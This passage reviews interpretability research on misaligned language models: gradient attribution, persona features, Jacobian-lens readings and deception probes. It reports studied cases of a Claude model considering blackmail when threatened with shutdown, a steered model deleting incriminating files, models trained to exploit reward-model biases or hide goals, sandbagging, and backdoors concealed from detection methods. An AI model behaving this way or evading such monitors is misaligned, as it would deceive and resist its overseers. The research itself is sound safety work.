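Model diffing requires two closely related models, and the features whose activations change most between them may not be the ones that cause a behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore ranked features using gradients instead of activation changes, which requires only the misaligned model. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one not, and looked for features that favoured the misaligned answer.

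For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the score is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the answer's log-loss, which rises as the model gives the answer a lower probability. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along $d_i$ were set to its average value. A positive score means the feature made the answer more likely. As with attribution patching, the estimate is poor where the output is saturated.

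Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the misaligned one, and average the difference over all the pairs. The invented numbers below show the calculation for four features at one token.

| Feature | Projection above average | Gradient, misaligned answer | Gradient, good answer | Score, misaligned | Score, good | Difference |
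|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active but irrelevant | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influential but at its average | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supports both answers | 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Favours the misaligned answer | 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

As in the three-unit example, ranking by activation alone would favour the first feature and ranking by gradient alone would favour the second, though neither feature made the misaligned answer more likely on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing multiply the two to find the features that did cause an answer, not just those that could. The last feature's score of 1.5 means that, if the linear estimate holds, returning the feature to its average would reduce the probability of the misaligned answer to about 22% of its original value.

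The score uses the activation's projection on the decoder direction and does not use the autoencoder's encoder. A feature can therefore score highly on a prompt where it is inactive in the autoencoder.

GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows, and comparing them cannot distinguish the two answers. The difference between the two scores comes entirely from the gradients, weighted by those activations. One could compare activations on the answers themselves, but these would also reflect the different words the model had already written.

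Attribution can identify what made a misaligned answer likely, but it cannot identify a decision to misbehave that was present in only one of the runs, because the model was in the same state before both answers and random sampling determined which one it gave. Shkolnikov makes a related point about a model that "secretly" chooses a number. If the model's state is identical in every run until it reveals the number, it cannot have chosen a different number in each run beforehand, even if it reveals different ones.

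### Attribution against activation difference

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. They collected 35 pairs of answers from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and 148 pairs from one that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way.

For each model, the researchers selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. For comparison, they selected the 100 with the largest difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered the misaligned model away from each feature and the aligned model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the new answers.

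Attribution did better in both cases and both steering directions. More of the features it selected changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Many of its top features for the health model had decoder directions close to the output vectors of words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan".

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using gradients, because the two methods also used different data. Attribution used pairs of good and bad answers from one model, while the activation ranking compared two models that might differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. Attribution's better results might come partly from the paired answers. The comparison by Guo and colleagues also favoured gradients over correlations and probe coefficients, and it is cleaner in this respect because every method used the same model and prompts.

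Testing by steering also favours a score that estimates causal effects, which is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing call their result unsurprising. Attribution was still not guaranteed to succeed, because it estimates how removing a feature affects fixed answers from the misaligned model, while the test graded newly sampled answers, half of the time from a different model.

The cutoff of 100 may have put the activation ranking at a further disadvantage. In the earlier study of GPT-4o, the same cutoff would have excluded six of the ten strongest features. Starting from activations is less of a disadvantage for a researcher who can steer with 1,000 features.

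### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both cases. It also steered the aligned models towards the bad behaviour more strongly than any other selected feature, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the aligned model showed no misalignment before steering.

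Dupre la Tour and Mossing named this the "provocative" feature. Its closest output words include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". The texts that activate it most are long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary. GPT-5 described the answers that steering with it produced as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary".

There is good evidence that this feature contributes to the behaviour. The feature scored highest on answers the models had actually given, and adding it to other models produced similar behaviour. It also contributes to more than one kind of behaviour, as we might expect if it represents a general aim.

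But the feature seems to represent a writing style. The texts that activate it share a tone and a subject, and nothing in the descriptions suggests a goal such as harming the user or winning the user's approval. It would also be odd for one feature to represent both goals, because a malicious answer works against the user while excessive validation flatters them, but both kinds of answer can be written in an exaggerated style.

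A style could even raise the misalignment score without changing the model's goals. Under the grading instructions from Wang and colleagues, an answer counts as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical actions. Violent rhetoric could easily meet that description. Rewriting the steered answers in a neutral tone before grading them would help show how much of the effect is due to rhetoric.

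The style may still bring an aim with it. A model that starts to write like an angry extremist may also start to imitate such a person's goals, and steering alone cannot distinguish this from a change of tone. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to reduce the bad answers, but it matters for predicting what the model would do when it has tools to act with and no reason to use inflammatory language.

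### Later tests of persona features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that the size of a feature's activation change only weakly indicates whether it causes misalignment. They repeated the model diffing on four open-weight models. For each model, they took the features that changed most and used written descriptions to choose about 30 candidates, such as features for manipulation or jailbreaks. About 20% of these caused misalignment when steered, but a feature's rank by activation change did not correlate with how effective steering it was.

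The features' descriptions were more informative. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with random features from the same high-ranking groups. For each feature, they measured the highest misalignment rate it could produce while the answers stayed coherent. This rate averaged 0.2% or less for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for those chosen by their descriptions. Knowing what a feature responds to can therefore help find causes, even when knowing how much its activation changed does not.

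Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The feature activates on attempts to turn the assistant "evil", and the steered model produced cruel plans in the voice of a self-proclaimed harmful assistant. Some answers described the plans as hypothetical, which fits role-play better than a settled aim to do harm.

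In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether features like these are needed for emergent misalignment to develop. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while penalizing changes in 20 features. When they chose the features by steering tests, the strongest penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers became incoherent. Penalizing the 20 features whose activations changed most reduced misalignment only partially, and penalizing random features did not reduce it.

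With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Repeating the search revealed new features in the same layer that could steer the behaviour. The original 20 features were evidently an important route to misalignment, but the model could learn to produce the same answers without them.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) makes the most direct attempt to separate a persona from a style. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, found a small set of directions common to all four, and built similar sets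 for contrasts in style and topic.

About 82% of the persona directions, measured by squared overlap, lay outside the style directions, and about 90% lay outside the topic directions. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised the rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

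These results make it less likely that emergent misalignment is only a matter of tone, at least in this model. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on, so it may have blocked any portrayal of a bad character. The overlap figures also don't measure the directions' effects. Adding only the part outside the style directions would better test whether style is responsible. Even if that part caused the misaligned answers, it would be evidence of a reckless character, which could give harmful advice without aiming to cause harm.

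## Detecting aims the model does not state

Attribution starts from a misaligned answer, but a model can give an unremarkable answer while it internally represents something its developers would want to know about, such as a goal it has learned to hide or the fact that it is being tested.

Evaluation awareness is the best-studied example. Developers usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, which can wrongly suggest that awareness is falling. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after the task, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0%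 for Opus 4.5.

### Reading and removal in a blackmail scenario

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for silent recognition of this kind using the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair, then that the same executive plans to shut it down that day.

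The lens listed "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read the news of the shutdown. Just before the model's reply, the list included "leverage", "murder" and "solution". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, though someone who saw only these words might have expected it to. Presumably a model also represents blackmail when it considers and rejects it.

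The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, early in the prompt. To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the lens directions for 28 related words and word fragments from the activations. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it now attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

As the earlier swaps showed, a concept can appear in the lens without affecting a particular output, so the reading alone does not show that recognizing the test affected the decision. The removal is evidence that the directions did affect it, but does not show how.

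In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda points out that the removed directions also make the model write words such as "scenario" and "testing". Removing them may simply stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next. Nanda still expects recognizing the test to have some effect of its own, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even when it did not mention a test.

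The numbers modestly support this argument. About 52 of the original 180 runs did not mention a test. If the missing words were all that mattered, we would expect roughly four of those runs to include blackmail, and none did. However, the runs came from six versions of the prompt, and those that did not mention a test may have come mostly from versions less likely to lead to blackmail.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

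Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an earlier experiment on the same model. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction.

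| Test | Mentions a test, unmodified | Misaligned, unmodified | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, steering away from ten random features reduced mentions of a test by less than the targeted steering did, and it never produced a misaligned action. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. Suppressing one of the directions also changed the model's behavior in a case where the unmodified model had not mentioned a test. The unmodified model refused to delete incriminating files, but the steered model deleted them. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

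Suppressing a direction may change a model's behaviour even if that direction explains little of what the model ordinarily does. To check this, researchers measured how active four of the features were in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance.

Neither experiment shows that the model was hiding a bad aim. In most of the blackmail runs after the removal, the model still refused, often saying that blackmail is wrong. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. In longer audits, the steered model mostly followed harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has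 had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Models with a known hidden aim

Testing whether a tool can detect a hidden aim requires a model that has one, so researchers train "model organisms", which are models with an implanted flaw. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two of them.

Marks and colleagues had built the first. They taught it that the reward models used to score its answers have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases and conceal this. The lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies included "reward" and "bias", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". The lens found neither word in a comparison model without the implanted objective, and the logit lens found neither in the misaligned model.

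The second organism, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made its reply begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens's top ten. They did the same at each stage of its training:

- Before the special training, these words hardly ever appeared.
- They were already common once the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat.
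- They became more common after reinforcement learning, during which the model learned to cheat.
- Safety training made them less common but did not eliminate them.

So the words appeared before the model had been rewarded for cheating, and at that stage they may have reflected what the documents were about. The later rise and fall is more consistent with a disposition to cheat, but it could also have occurred because the subject became more and then less prominent. The same question applies to the first organism. It had learned both that reward models are biased and that it should exploit this, whereas the comparison model had learned neither. A model that knew about the biases but did not exploit them might have produced the same two words.

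Nanda was very impressed that the lens could find "reward" and "bias", because teams of researchers had taken a long time to uncover that objective. But Nanda suspects that such training makes a model constantly represent its narrow subject, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models. The coding result impressed Nanda less, because broad misalignment of that kind probably has a prominent direction that is easy to find.

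A suitable control can change the conclusion. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found this with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as highly for a control. The method had therefore detected that the model had learned to recognise the trigger, not how the model would respond to it. A similar control for the cheating model could be trained on documents about the same cheats in which the models refuse to use them.

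### Three tools on one task

Testing a detector of silent evaluation awareness is difficult because nobody knows which prompts the model recognized as tests. Asking the model changes the situation, and the source of a prompt is not a reliable guide because a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that supplies the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning.

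How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told about its situation. When the system prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every benchmark. When the prompt stated only that the model belonged to the invented family, it appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%. The model therefore recognizes exam questions as evaluations far more often than it recognizes safety tests, unless it is told whether it is being evaluated.

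The task was to predict from activations whether the sign would appear. Donnelly and colleagues compared ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer, such as whether the model believes it is in an evaluation. They built all three tools on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign means.

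They measured performance by AUC, which is the same as the AUROC used earlier for probes. Suppose two prompts that lead to the sign have scores of 3 and 1, and two that don't lead to it have scores of 2 and 0. Of the four ways to pair a prompt from the first group with one from the second, the first group's prompt scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks prompts, so its user still has to choose a score above which to raise an alarm.

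The table gives the best results for each kind of tool and the lens score that used the original word list. All come from the position just before the model begins to reason.

| Prompts | Best probe | Lens, original words | Lens, extended words | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
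| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH results deserve little weight because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.519 and 0.657 for the two lens scores, and 0.562 for the oracle. No tool did clearly better than chance on Triggers, which, like EvalAwareBench, was designed to study evaluation awareness.

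These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the best probe, lens score and oracle question were chosen using the same labels used to score them. When Donnelly and colleagues gave the untrained model the same choice of 18 phrasings, it reached 0.580, so training the oracle added little. However, all the tools were built on the original model, so some of their errors may come from changes that fine-tuning made to the activations.

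### Why the word list matters

The two lens columns use the same matrices and activations and differ only in which words count as signs of a test. Changing the words moves the median from near chance to the best in the comparison.

The original score, from Gurnee and colleagues, is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens minus the average for a hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". It worked fairly well in their own tests. For instance, when they rewrote evaluation prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, eight of them by a statistically significant amount.

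Many of those prompts were staged scenarios, which "fictional" describes well. A multiple-choice chemistry question is also a test, but it isn't fictional. The organism's sign mostly follows exam-like features, so a score based on "fictional" may miss what the model has recognized. The extended score uses more words and subtracts deployment-related words instead of unrelated ones. The comparison does not show which change helped more.

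Choosing the words in advance at least prevents researchers from adjusting them to fit the results. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a preselected list to measure whether a model recognizes dangerous requests, although the list is drawn from words that had appeared in the lens for the same models the paper evaluates.

### Directions that steer but do not detect

The comparison included two kinds of probe. Those built from prompts that state the situation outright, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator", had median AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.56. This may be partly because such directions depend heavily on the wording of the prompts, as Noël found earlier. The best probe was built from passages in the original model's own reasoning that mentioned a test.

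One direction of the first kind was nevertheless the most effective for steering. On WildChat, adding it raised the rate of the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.9%. As a detector on the same prompts, it had an AUC of 0.477, no better than chance. The distinction between reading and removal therefore applies here too. An experiment like those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 can show that a direction affects test recognition even if its natural activation does not indicate which prompts the model has recognized as tests.

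### Probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes trained to detect strategic deception directly. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes their results as strong in several settings but not yet robust.

A probe with a perfect test score may still fail to generalize. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe in a small Qwen model on true and false answers about one subject (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. The AUC was 1.000 in every case. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

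Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used much more varied data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They avoided the question of intent by targeting knowing falsehoods, which they defined as statements the model believes to be false. In most of the training examples, the transcript reveals the truth. For example, the assistant gives a wrong answer and then claims to have answered accurately. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so it can detect patterns that a linear probe cannot.

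The hardest test used eight model organisms trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The researchers asked each one about its own goal and goals it did not have. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so a reader could not tell which it was from the transcript. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five organisms, 83% and 81% for two others, and 63% for the last, which was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

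This is a striking improvement, since an earlier study had found probes ineffective on seven of these organisms. But the researchers probably made the task easier by keeping only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not. A much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to answer "No" or "Yes" to the added question, did as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8%. Both methods need an investigator who has already thought of the right goal to ask about.

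One model organism recommended a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe flagged 94% of the organism's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users, the same as the probe's false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when playing its role for free users, may believe it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested it only as a free user would find no sign of the goal.

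### An aim, a topic or a suspicion

A deception probe is trained to detect one particular thing, but the Jacobian lens gives a word without indicating whose behaviour it describes. Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" and related words in very different situations.

| Situation | Words in the lens | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reads the blackmail scenario | "fake", "fictional" | The situation is staged |
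| Claude reads search results that an auditor invented | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | Someone else is trying to deceive it |
| Claude fails to find a bug and decides to insert one | "panic", "fake" | Its own plan is dishonest |
| Claude plays a character | "fictional", "disclaimer" | The coming reply is not in its own voice |

In the second case, the earlier one in which Claude made up its own search results, a monitor that searched for words related to fraud would have flagged a model that was itself the target of a deception. The case also shows how useful a reading can be, since Nanda admits he would not have thought of suspicion of an attack as the explanation.

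The surrounding text often suggests which interpretation of a word is right, but it can also be the reason the word appears. In another audit, "hiding" appeared just as the model called a tool, before the tool returned the wrong answer that the model later concealed. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

Better-matched comparisons can separate some of these meanings. Prosvirnin and colleagues compare dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound alarming. If danger words appear more often for the dangerous requests, vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the difference. That result would still show only that the model recognizes danger, and a model can recognize a dangerous request and comply anyway. Under the earlier four-part test for claims about intent, a word in the lens at most begins to satisfy the first part,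 by giving evidence that the model represents something related to the aim.

### What a negative reading is worth

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is pursuing a hidden aim. A tool detects half of such aims and raises a false alarm in 10% of models without one. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 12\%.$$

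If the tool detected 90% of hidden aims, the same negative result would lower the chance that the model has one to about 3%. An investigator can therefore conclude little from a negative result without knowing how often the tool misses hidden aims, and nobody knows that rate for real ones.

These methods probably miss some aims. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can carry out well-practised tasks without the representations that the lens reads, and a thoroughly trained bad habit might work the same way. The lens may also miss an aim that has no single-word name. A probe for falsehoods can miss an aim that the model does not believe it has. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this explains the probe's weak result on the model organism that underperformed at mathematics, because the probe's AUC rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

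Training can also hide the evidence from some methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized backdoored models for differing from the original on prompts without the trigger. Words related to the backdoor then ranked far lower in the lists produced by methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text. Comparing the weights still revealed these words, although a different kind of training could hide a backdoor from that method too.

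Tools can also disagree about whether a representation exists. A natural language autoencoder is trained to turn an activation into a written description and then reconstruct the activation from that description. In one transcript, a distressed user wrote in English and Claude answered in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had taken the user for a Russian speaker from the start of the message. The lens showed no words related to Russian before "vodka", and an automated auditor using it concluded that no such representation existed. The auditor should have concluded only that the lens had not found one. But the autoencoder could be wrong instead, since its descriptions sometimes include details that are not in the activation.

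Positive readings are also hard to use when the event is rare, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones. In about 94,000 positions from audits of Claude Opus 4.6, a method based on the autoencoder flagged 198 as silent evaluation awareness. A detector that caught all 198 and raised a false alarm at only 1% of the other positions would still produce about 940 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. The lens score was much less accurate than this hypothetical detector, with an AUC of 0.853 on a sample of these positions.

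Gurnee and colleagues make a limited case for auditing with the lens. Once the matrices have been computed, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer and no labelled examples, so developers could scan many transcripts and select some for closer review. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that this monitoring would be sufficient. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but thinks the same is true of almost every existing interpretability technique. If lens readings suggested that a model had silently recognized a test, Nanda would consider this moderately more likely and look for confirmation with other methods.
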